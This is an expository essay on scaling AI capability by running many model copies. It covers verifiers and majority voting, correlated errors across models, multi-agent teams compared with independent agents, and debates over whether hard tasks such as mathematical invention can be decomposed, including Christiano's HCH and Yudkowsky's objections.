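A verifier has to be very accurate if correct answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and p, the chance that an attempt is correct, is 0.001. A thousand attempts will produce, on average, one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass, so only about one in eleven accepted answers is correct. More attempts produce more of both in the same proportion. To make use of repeated attempts when p is one in a million, the operator needs a verifier that accepts fewer than about one in a million wrong answers.

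A proof checker can come close to that standard, but test suites often fall short. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results when run twice on the same solution. In the programming contests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. Graded scores are also unreliable, because the highest-scoring attempt has usually had some luck in the scoring. If the verifier's random error is as large as the real differences in quality, the top-scoring attempt of a hundred is on average only 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one.

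Most tasks have no sound verifier, so operators choose among answers by a vote or with a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people would judge good. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, at least one of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers was correct for 82.9% of problems after 100 attempts and 98.4% after 10,000. Over the same range, the best selection method that Brown and colleagues tried improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Some of the correct answers it missed may have been lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. But when Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to easier problems, they found sound reasoning in over 90%, so a better verifier would usually have had a well-reasoned solution to pick.

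*ScaleDiag* (2026) found a similar gap in a very different task, working out where on a screen to click. Perfect selection from eight attempts would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing the most central of the eight positions changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, because the correct position had often come up only once or twice.

### Why a vote can fail

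In a majority vote, the operator returns the answer that the most copies gave. As the number of copies grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that a single copy will give it, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. Suppose that a copy gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts will include the correct answer with 97% probability, but a large enough vote will almost always be wrong. If no wrong answer had a probability above 10%, the correct answer would almost always win a large enough vote.

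This second case is common enough to make voting useful. Bay and Yearick tested a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 500 of the MATH problems. For only 20% of the problems was the model right in more than half of its attempts, but voting got 45% right. Voting accuracy had nearly stopped improving after 64 attempts, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer reached 88% after 256.

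On harder questions, voting among copies can lower accuracy more often than it raises it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A vote of 64 copies was less accurate than a single copy on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because a vote loses little accuracy on questions that a single copy rarely answers correctly and can gain a lot on others. Near-unanimous votes were also unreliable. On the questions where copies agreed most, the first model's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and the second's only 28.6%.

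Majority voting is more accurate with stronger models, but when the vote is wrong, the correct answer is often missing from all the attempts. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition questions to three openly available models that reason at length. A majority vote over 16 attempts was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, at least one attempt had the correct answer in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method for choosing among the attempts could have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

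Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the voted answers with eight further attempts, changing an answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. When the same model reasoned again, the result hardly ever changed. When the model wrote programs to compute the answer, and changes required at least six of the eight to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 errors per hundred questions and introduced none. Running a program seems to provide evidence that further reasoning does not, though the programs changed few answers and Ma and Zhang did not isolate the cause.

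### Whether different models help

The mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the corresponding result for voters with shared causes of error. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the fraction of cases in which those causes push each voter's accuracy below one half. For example, suppose one question in ten is a trick question, and each copy is right 20% of the time on those and 90% of the time on the rest. A single copy is then right 83% of the time. A majority vote among many copies is right about 90% of the time, and adding more copies does not raise this further.

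Models from different companies also tend to make the same errors, so mixing them does not reliably remove the shared causes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports an extreme case in which a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly known connection.

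Part of the loss in the Colombian test comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. But judges of similar ability also gain little from voting together. *SLMJury* (2026) formed every possible jury of three from the five small models that were best at judging answers, and the best jury was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Ma and Zhang found that adding a stronger model's attempts could improve a weaker model's vote, but did not show that this was better than using the stronger model alone.

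### How varied the attempts are

Sameness matters differently for open-ended work, where copies are useful partly because they might have different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar they were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers from the whole collection. Different models also gave similar answers. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

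Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too weak a baseline, because answers to the same request share a topic even when their ideas differ. Among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so a shared topic explains only part of the effect. Neither group collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether people would have been more original.

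In the newer test, 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models still compared time to a river, but others compared it to a pickpocket or, in 2.9% of answers, a glacier. A hundred more answers from the same mix of models would have a 95% chance of including the glacier, although the operator would need some way to recognise that it was the better metaphor. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied. An operator can therefore get more varied ideas from the same copies by giving them different instructions, at least when the model is already able to produce those ideas.

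### Combining whole attempts

An operator can also replace the vote with a model that reads the candidate answers and then chooses one or writes a new one. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains such a model to recover correct answers that only a minority of copies gave. These models can use more information when the copies are agents, meaning instances that use tools over many steps, because each agent leaves a long record of searches and partial findings that is not used in a vote.

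In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of an agent on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. A single copy of GLM-4.7-Flash answered 27% of questions correctly, and at least one of eight copies was right on 59%. Voting among the eight answers scored 33%, and choosing the copy that reported the most confidence scored 51%. The best method scored 56% by using one more instance of the same model to search the eight records, compare their evidence and write an answer. Across the benchmarks and models tested, this extra step added about 6% to the cost of the eight runs.

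Reading the records can also produce a correct answer when selection cannot, because one copy may have found half of the answer and another copy the other half. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents, the combined answers were right more often than pass@8, so some of them must have solved tasks that all eight copies had failed. However, Lee and colleagues got this result using a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, as the reader, and its own ability may explain the extra successes. A test could separate the two explanations by using a reader no stronger than the copies and comparing the arrangement with best-of-N at the same total compute.

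## Copies that work as a team

Members of a team exchange information while they work, so one can build on another's discovery or avoid an approach that another has found useless. But reading and writing messages uses tokens, and the exchange may lead the whole team to adopt the same bad idea.

To show that communication helps, researchers have to compare the team with an alternative that uses about as much computation. A team of ten uses roughly ten times as much as one agent, so beating one agent proves little. Researchers can instead compare the team with the best result from ten independent copies, or with a single agent that works ten times as long. It would be more surprising for the team to beat the longer-running agent, since one agent with enough time and memory could in principle carry out every member's steps itself.

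### Why sharing progress saves time

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, explain the benefit with a simple model. A task requires m improvements, one after another, and a verifier confirms each one. Let X_ij be the time that agent i needs for improvement j. Without communication, each of k agents has to make all m improvements itself, and the group finishes when its fastest member does:

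T_independent = min_i (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im).

If the agents share each improvement as soon as one of them has made it, they all start the next stage together, and

T_team = min_i X_i1 + min_i X_i2 + … + min_i X_im.

The team is never slower than the independent agents in this model, because a different member can be the fastest at each stage. Suppose there are ten stages, each of which takes an agent an hour on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. One agent needs ten hours on average, the fastest of five independent agents needs between six and seven, and a team of five needs two. With a deadline of five hours, the team succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, at least one of the five independent agents succeeds 15% of the time, and a single agent succeeds 3% of the time.

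The advantage shrinks if sharing makes the agents repeat each other's searches. If the five agents together explore only two directions, the team needs five hours instead of two. If the task has only one stage, the agents have nothing useful to share until one of them finishes it.

In this model, a team gains only speed. One agent working for 25 hours has exactly the same chance of finishing as five agents working for five hours, because an hour of searching is worth the same whoever does it. If a real team of five outperforms one agent given five times as long, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

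### A game that only teams finished

Park and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found such a case in the experiment that Understanding AI described, in which only the team completed one of the tasks. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple grid-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Each game has six to ten levels.

The agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical instructions and no assigned roles. They shared a folder containing a log of findings and failures. Under the instructions, each agent had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's only after seeing a clearly better result.

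On a game called LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five finished the game in 13 of 20. Given those failures, a single agent's chance of finishing is unlikely to be above about 4.6%. Even at that rate, an operator would need 23 independent copies to match the teams' 65% success rate.

Park and colleagues then varied the budget, measured in game moves, on LP85 and a second game, SB26. They chose both games because teams did well on them.

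| Arrangement | Total moves allowed | Finished LP85 | Finished SB26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 budget | 0% | 1.6% |
| One agent with a longer run | 5 budgets | 10% at most | 0% |
| Five independent agents | 5 budgets | 0% | 8% |
| Team of five | 5 budgets | 65% | 15% |
| Team of five sharing one agent's budget | 1 budget | 0% | 0% |

The team's success on LP85 therefore can't be due to extra moves alone. Possibly, a single agent that misunderstands a game keeps the misunderstanding in its context, while other members of a team may not share it. Park and colleagues did not test this. It would be useful to compare the team with a single agent that restarts several times with an empty context and keeps only its notes. If that agent finished LP85 as often as the team, the benefit would come from fresh starts and good notes, and a single copy could get the same benefit.

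Reading, writing and thinking did not count as moves, and the teams did more of all three. By the end, they had written nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. However, independent agents would have needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three to match its overall success rate, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five. Independent agents did better when each agent had written fewer than about 400,000 tokens, because the teams spent much of their early effort on coordination.

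Across all 25 games, teams of five finished 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team would have taken 33 independent agents. The whole difference comes from four games, because no team of five finished any of the other 21. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark, so a better model made far more difference than four extra copies.

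Individual members of a team also played better than agents working alone. On the benchmark's measure of efficiency, which compares an agent's number of moves with the number people need, a single agent scored 3.8% and the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%. All the agents had the same weights, so the improvement came from the notes that other members had put in their contexts. In one sense the capability was already there, since an instance that finishes a game with the right notes in its context could presumably have done so if a person had written them. But the team produced the notes without a person's help, which extended what the system could do.

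### How members build on each other's work

Two longer tasks show how team members helped each other. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces, made of small squares, into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 60 single agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, so both groups had the same total agent-hours. The best team's program filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3% for the best single agent's program and 89.4% for the best published result.

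The winning team improved its program in stages. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many occupied squares as possible, but its version was too slow to help much. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try each piece in every orientation. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. The best single agent had also tried the contact rule, so one copy could come up with the idea alone. However, it did not develop the rule as far in three hours.

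Teams still outperformed single agents when both had more time. With up to 72 hours, the better of two teams of four agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 92.2%, while the best of twelve single agents reached 89.3%, even though the single agents could use more agent-hours in total. The longer team runs probably fell short of the 94.5% from the three-hour experiment by chance, since there were only two per model and Park and colleagues reported the best run each time.

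In the second task, agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents. The smallest human design that Park and colleagues knew of came to 2,461 bytes when they compressed it in the same format. The team was behind for the first hour and ahead from then on. It was also ahead when the researchers compared the runs by tokens written.

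The teams' advantage over independent agents disappeared when the agents had no reliable way to check their progress. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and its official checker runs only after the agent has finished. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent completed 52.5% of the tasks, and teams of two completed 60.7%. At least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%, but an operator could match that rate only by always knowing which of the two attempts was right, so one without a verifier might still prefer the team. The 1.7-point difference is also small for an experiment with only two team attempts per task.

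### Ten small teams or one large one

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested larger groups on 12 tasks, from speeding up code for graphics chips to locating the source of groundwater pollution. Their main model was Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion weights. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on one task, and could usually check its score along the way. Team members had no manager and no roles, but they could post and read messages on a shared forum. The researchers compared teams with the same number of independent agents working the same hours. They did not equalize token use, and team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents.

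One task was to write a program that classifies the nodes of a network. A single agent scored 52.1 out of 100 on average, the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. Taking the best of ten attempts added 17 points, and communication added another 10.

Communication helped less on most of the other tasks. A team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of the 12 tasks, with an average gain of 10%. Most of that gain came from one task, filling gaps in a mathematical proof that a computer could check, where teams scored 23.2 and the best of ten independent agents scored 12.2. Without this task, the average gain would be about 3%. Teams did worst on a task where almost every attempt failed, which left the members with little to share.

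The best evidence that teams can outperform independent copies comes from a task in which agents sped up a calculation on a graphics chip. The scores of 100 independent agents clustered just below 12, with a best of 11.8. Teams of ten agents averaged 13.1, and eight of the ten teams beat the best independent agent. Since so many independent agents had stopped at about the same level, running a few hundred more probably wouldn't have raised the best score much.

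The most effective way to deploy 100 agents was usually to split them into ten separate teams of ten and keep only the best team's result. This beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The expected best score rises only slowly with the number of attempts, so making ten attempts instead of 100 lowers it only a little. If teams and single agents vary by the same amount, the best of ten teams beats the best of 100 agents as long as the average team is at least about one standard deviation better than the average agent. In the network task, the average team was 2.3 standard deviations better.

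On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran very large teams, the average score fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the single team lost to the best of 100 independent agents. A likely cause is that members copied each other too readily. In one team of nine, after one agent found a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score.

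This decline is weaker evidence than it sounds. Wang and colleagues had at most two results for each task at each of these sizes, because a single team of 100 could need 140 expensive chips at once. At the two largest sizes, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so members may have missed useful older ones. Two teams of 50 got the maximum score on the network task, which suggests that large teams can sometimes work well.

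Putting one agent in charge made the results worse. When a manager assigned all the work and the other agents could report only to it, teams of ten scored below the best of ten independent agents on the three tasks that Wang and colleagues reported. The other agents had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager.

### What a single agent does with more time

On the network task, single agents improved very little with extra time, averaging 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. At that rate, a single agent seems unlikely to reach the team's 79.0 by working ten times as long. But Wang and colleagues tested only a doubling of the time, on one task, and all the agents had planned for twelve hours.

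A team of two agents working for six hours each, which uses the same number of agent-hours as one agent working for twelve, averaged 57.4. The better of two independent agents averaged 57.6, so with only two members, the team's whole gain came from having a second attempt.

In *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), up to eight copies of one model shared notes while they searched the web for the same hard-to-find facts. Each copy's own accuracy rose until the team had about five members, then levelled off. Copies in larger teams also needed fewer searches each, because they could use what others had found.

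Some of this gain comes from training, because Hu and colleagues trained a separate model to write the notes and find the relevant ones. Each agent had the same tool-use limit in every arrangement, but total tokens and cost were not equal. Hu and colleagues compared their teams mainly with single agents and with teams under a coordinator, so the results do not show how much better the teams with notes did than independent copies would have.

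### Whether weaker copies can replace a stronger model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether many weak agents could compete with a few strong ones at the same cost. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On eight tasks, they compared the best result from five Sol agents with the best result from as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy. The Qwen teams won on four of the eight.

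On the proof task, running more Qwen agents made up for their lower ability. One Sol agent beat one team of ten Qwen agents, but eight Qwen teams, which together cost as much as five Sol agents, scored 52.0 to the Sol agents' 47.9. Sol's scores varied little between runs, so repeating it added little, while the best Qwen score kept rising as more teams ran. On the graphics-chip task, however, one Sol run scored 20.2, while the best of ten Qwen teams averaged 16.5.

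This experiment shows that more agents can substitute for better ones on some tasks at current prices, but the results depend on how the researchers calculated cost. Wang and colleagues based the cost of the Qwen agents on the chips they occupied and the cost of the Sol agents on OpenAI's list prices. When they priced both by the token, Qwen matched or beat Sol on six of the eight tasks. The two groups also used different amounts of computation, and the Sol agents all worked alone, whereas a team of them would be harder to beat.

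The tasks also had scores that a weak agent could improve somewhat, so they do not test whether many copies could do something that one copy could not do at all. Stronger models also seemed to need teamwork less. When Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose single agents already did well on several tasks, teams beat independent agents at every budget on only three of eight tasks.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that the answer depends on which job the weaker copies do. They used ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which agents must recreate a program that they can run but whose code they cannot read. Hidden tests check whether the new program behaves like the original. In each team, a lead agent divided up the work and combined the results. The agents ran one of three versions of GPT-5.6, which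 from strongest to weakest are Sol, Terra and Luna.

A team with a Terra lead and Luna workers scored 10.3% lower than a single Sol agent, so the workers did not make up for the weaker lead. Luna workers could be very useful to a Sol lead, though. When sixteen of them only explored the original program and helped plan, the team came within 1.4 points of a smaller all-Sol team and cost 70% less. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored lower than a single Sol agent.

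The difference makes sense for this task. Even a less capable worker can try the original program with new inputs and bring back facts that the lead can use. Code the workers write is harder to use, because the lead has to make the parts fit together and one worker's mistakes can spoil the rest.

Teams made up entirely of Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. Samway and colleagues measured the improvement per dollar rather than giving the teams and the single agent equal budgets. Their main comparison is with a single attempt by one agent, which leaves open whether several independent attempts would have been a better use of the money.

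Most of the benefit came from dividing the work. In the basic arrangement, workers received a task and reported back when they finished. When Samway and colleagues also let the agents message each other at any time, Sol and Terra teams did no better, and Luna teams scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower. Most messages from Sol teams were reports to a lead that would have received the workers' results anyway. In Park and colleagues' games, by contrast, players used messages to share rules or solutions that the other players had not found.

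### From one agent to a thousand

Another group at Microsoft Research tested much larger teams on ProgramBench's five hardest tasks (Zhan, Song and colleagues, *Agensh*, 2026). In their system, Agensh, agents choose their own work without a lead. They announce what they intend to do, share their findings on a common board, and merge their code into one program. All the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and every team had six hours.

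The average share of hidden tests that the programs passed rose slowly at first:

| Number of agents | Average over five tasks | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | not given |
| 32 | 26.5% | not given |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | not run | 55.1% |

Pandoc, which converts documents between formats, was the only program that Zhan and colleagues tried to rebuild with 1,024 agents. The agents started a few seconds apart, so the team of 1,024 worked for about 4,800 agent-hours in total, compared with about 700 for the team of 128 and six for the single agent. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 took about seven times as much work and added 4.1 percentage points.

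Larger teams also reached the same level sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests by half an hour, 32 agents by an hour, and eight agents by an hour and a half. The single agent took more than two hours but got there before the six hours were up.

Zhan and colleagues matched the time limit but not the cost or the number of tokens, and they did not compare the teams with independent copies. Their results therefore show what more agents can achieve before a deadline, but not whether one agent could eventually get as far. That may be hard to test because single agents rarely worked for the full six hours. The researchers had to add an instruction telling the agent that there was always something left to do.

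As the teams grew, the agents also organised themselves in more elaborate ways. A team of eight agreed on how the parts of a program should connect and wrote those parts separately. In the team of 128 that worked on pandoc, two agents devised a procedure for checking and merging code, which others adopted. Several of the 1,024 agents specialised in combining other agents' work. All of them had received the same instructions apart from an identification number. Copies can therefore take on different jobs without different training, although this does not show that the specialists did those jobs any better than other copies would have.

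Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest more clearly that the main benefit of a large team is speed. According to Understanding AI, the system card that reports these tests shows the biggest improvement between one agent and ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. At any given time limit, the larger teams used more total computation, since 100 agents working for two hours use ten times as many agent-hours as 10 agents.

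An earlier Anthropic experiment, which Park and colleagues summarise, shows how a larger search can look like an advantage of teamwork. Agents that coordinated found more security flaws in software than independent agents did, but they also used more tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, Claude Mythos Preview used about the same number of tokens per flaw whether or not the agents coordinated.

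### Ten thousand agents on a mathematical problem

The largest case so far has no comparison with fewer agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working together for a few days, had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the proof is correct, it is a remarkable result for the system as a whole, but it would not show that the system needed so many agents.

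OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary. Understanding AI reports that he thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried it because running thousands of agents costs so much. Brown gave most of the credit to the new model, which the company had not released, and less than a tenth to the use of many agents.

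Brown's opinion carries some weight because he works on multi-agent systems and might be expected to stress their importance. But a percentage of the credit is hard to interpret if the result needed both a strong model and many agents, because taking away either one would have lost the whole result. It is also unclear how to count OpenAI's training of its models to work with other agents, since the training improved the model but is useful mainly in a team.

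Understanding AI suggests Brown may have meant that one instance would probably have found the proof eventually, and the other 9,999 only sped it up. Park and colleagues' results on LP85 cast doubt on this, because a single agent with five times the budget still did far worse than a team of five. But LP85 is a game in which an agent can get stuck on a wrong guess, so it may be a poor guide to mathematics, and their agents were much weaker than OpenAI's new model.

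OpenAI could test this further by giving the new model the same problem with one agent, 100 agents and 1,000 agents, keeping the total number of tokens the same. It could also give the problem to 10,000 agents running an older model. If they failed and a small team running the new model succeeded, that would support Brown. Once the proof is public, the experiment will need either a new problem of similar difficulty or a model that was trained before then and has no internet access.

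## Can decomposition reach tasks that training did not cover?

The teams that rebuilt a document converter had a large job, but programmers had written such converters before, and models had learned from their code. It is harder to say what a system can do with a task that its training did not cover, even if it can divide the task into steps that its training did cover. The argument that this will work has four premises:

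1. The task divides into parts.
2. Each part lies within the model's range.
3. Finding the division also lies within its range.
4. So does recombining and checking the results.

The system can do the task, whether it uses one copy or ten thousand, if all four are true and each part is reliable enough that errors do not accumulate over a long task.

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who knows the words "jump" and "twice" can obey the instruction "jump twice" the first time they hear it. The argument is that much larger tasks work in the same way.

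### Long multiplication

There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to choose two twenty-digit numbers, so a model that has to multiply two of them has almost certainly never seen that product. But the method taught in schools reduces every such task to products of single digits, of which there are only a hundred, together with carrying and adding. To multiply 347 by 26:

- 347 × 6: 7 × 6 is 42, so write 2 and carry 4. Then 4 × 6 + 4 is 28, so write 8 and carry 2. Then 3 × 6 + 2 is 20. The result is 2,082.
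- 347 × 20: double 347 and add a zero, which gives 6,940.
- 2,082 + 6,940 = 9,022.

Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products. The method also specifies where each result goes, so it covers how to recombine them. A quick check is to add up the digits of each number until a single digit is left. For 347 × 26, this gives 5 and 8, whose product, 40, reduces to 4. The answer, 9,022, should also reduce to 4, and it does. The check would miss two swapped digits, but multiplying in the other order would probably catch them.

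All four premises are true here because people worked out the method long ago and textbooks explain it. The model's training covered the method but not these particular numbers, so the task was less new than it seemed.

### The equation of the fifth degree

The quadratic formula gives the solutions of an equation in x² from its coefficients, using only arithmetic and a square root. In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano published similar methods for equations in x³ and x⁴, and for more than 250 years mathematicians looked for one that would work for x⁵.

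Suppose an operator could run any number of copies of a model that knows all the mathematics of 1700, and wanted a general formula for solving fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots. The operator might give each copy a different family of substitutions to try, since substitutions had worked for lower degrees. Each subtask would be within the model's abilities, and a proposed formula would be easy to test. But every copy would fail, because no such formula exists, as Niels Abel proved in 1824. Some fifth-degree equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots, and Évariste Galois found out which. He studied the ways to rearrange an equation's solutions that preserve all the algebraic relations between them. These rearrangements form what is now called a group, and its structure determines whether the equation can be solved this way. Nobody in 1700 could have made finding the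 group a subtask, because the concept did not yet exist.

In one sense, the work did divide into parts. In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange showed that the older methods depended on how certain expressions change when the solutions are swapped, and Abel and Galois built on this. Undergraduates now learn the whole argument in small steps. But people who already had the concept worked out those steps, while Lagrange had to decide what to study without knowing where it would lead. The weak premise in this example is that the model could find the division.

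### A nation that simulates a brain

A more general argument seems to avoid the problem. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads a symbol on a tape, looks up what to do in a table, writes a symbol and moves one square. With the right table and enough tape and time, it can carry out any computation. So every computation divides into steps that any model could do.

In a similar thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, the population of China reproduces the workings of a brain for an hour, with each person following simple rules and signalling to others by radio. Block wanted to cast doubt on the theory that having a mind depends only on how the parts work together, because it seems odd that a nation could feel pain. But if all that matters is what the system can do, his example supports the argument, as does the case of the ten thousand people simulating Einstein's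 brain with pencils.

In the universality argument, it is easy to divide the task, do the parts and recombine the results only because somebody has already found the program. The citizens need a complete set of rules, and whoever wrote them must have known in great detail how the brain works. Likewise, ten thousand copies that can follow any rules still need someone to give them the right rules.

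The universality argument also applies to finding a program, because that search is itself a computation and divides into trivial steps. The copies could run every possible program, starting with the shortest and giving each a little more time in turn, until a verifier accepted a result. In principle, this would work for any task that has a verifier and a program that solves it. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, and 1,000 bits store only about two lines of text. A good mathematician avoids nearly all of this search by knowing which ideas are worth trying, and the universality argument does not explain how the copies would acquire that ability.

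### Factored cognition and HCH

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has explored a more practical kind of division called factored cognition, in which many workers each do a small and mostly independent piece of reasoning. The pieces are much larger than a step of Turing's machine, but no worker needs to understand the whole problem. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a session from a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the example of a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question about theoretical physics, with no training in the subject. The person will fail alone, but might do better with 100 assistants who also have 15 minutes each, or if each assistant had 100 assistants of their own. The last arrangement involves 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work.

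Christiano calls the limiting case HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Suppose a man called Hugh can ask a machine questions, and the machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine himself. Let H₀(q) be Hugh's own answer to a question q, and let Hₙ₊₁(q) be his answer when he can consult Hₙ. If the answers settle on one answer as n grows, that is HCH's answer. To find 347 × 26, Hugh could ask the machine for 347 × 6 and 347 × 20, then add the results. But if he were asked about the equation of the fifth degree in 1700, he would not know which smaller questions would help.

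Christiano hoped to make powerful AI safer by training it to imitate people who have this kind of help, then using the trained AI as the help in the next round. The plan works only if Hugh and his copies can do more together than Hugh can alone. *AGISF Week 4* describes a possible threshold of ability above which a large enough group could do any task. It leaves open whether people are above the threshold, and cites the Moon landing as evidence that they are, since nobody could have managed it alone. But the engineers had years to learn about rockets and about each other's work, so their success is weak evidence about people who have 15 minutes each. *AGISF Week 4* also doubts that GPT-2, even with the best ways of dividing its reasoning into steps, could match the later GPT-3, which would put GPT-2 below any such threshold.

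### Can insight divide into short pieces of work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, set out his objections in an exchange with Christiano on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines copies of an agent that each run for at most one day. Each copy starts out knowing arithmetic and is clever enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. Yudkowsky asks how a system of such agents could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

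The Hessian is a table of second derivatives. It records how the slope of the network's error with respect to each weight changes when any other weight changes. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too many to work out. The method avoids this by finding only the effect of the Hessian H in one chosen direction v, for example with

Hv ≈ (∇f(w + εv) − ∇f(w)) / ε,

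where ∇f(w) is the list of slopes at the weights w, and ε is a small number. Two lists of a million slopes then do the job of the full table.

Yudkowsky chose this example because he knows of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it. Second derivatives alone are easier to explain, since a teacher can compare them to acceleration. Even if a good metaphor for the whole method existed, he thinks only someone who understood calculus would be likely to find it. No agent lives long enough to learn calculus, so no agent will understand the method. The system could invent it only by having the agents run a program that none of them understood. Yudkowsky compares such an agent to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

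Yudkowsky accepts that such a system could have abilities its members lack, but he objects that nobody has explained where the program would come from. He also worries about safety, since well-meaning agents cannot steer work they do not understand.

Christiano agreed that his arrangement could do no better than one person who thinks for as long as he likes, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be divided, and he wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results. He said the machine learning of the time was far from being able to invent new algorithms like this one, though he thought his approach could manage things that looked even harder to him.

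A series of short-lived thinkers is not quite equivalent to one long-lived thinker, though. Someone who thinks about a problem for years can learn calculus along the way. The short-lived agents can only leave notes, and each has to understand its predecessor's notes before it can add anything. If that takes all day, the series stops making progress.

Some jobs are easy to hand over. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a forum post about an experiment in which people took turns on mathematical problems, describes a problem that required a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Somebody could program this test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, but somebody first had to notice that it would help.

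Yudkowsky's example no longer applies to current models, because they already know calculus. An instance can also read a textbook's worth of notes in seconds. His objection still applies to a new concept if the explanation, including its prerequisites, is too long for the context, or if the model cannot learn to use the concept from an explanation. In these cases, a developer would have to train the model on the concept.

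### When a worker sees only one part

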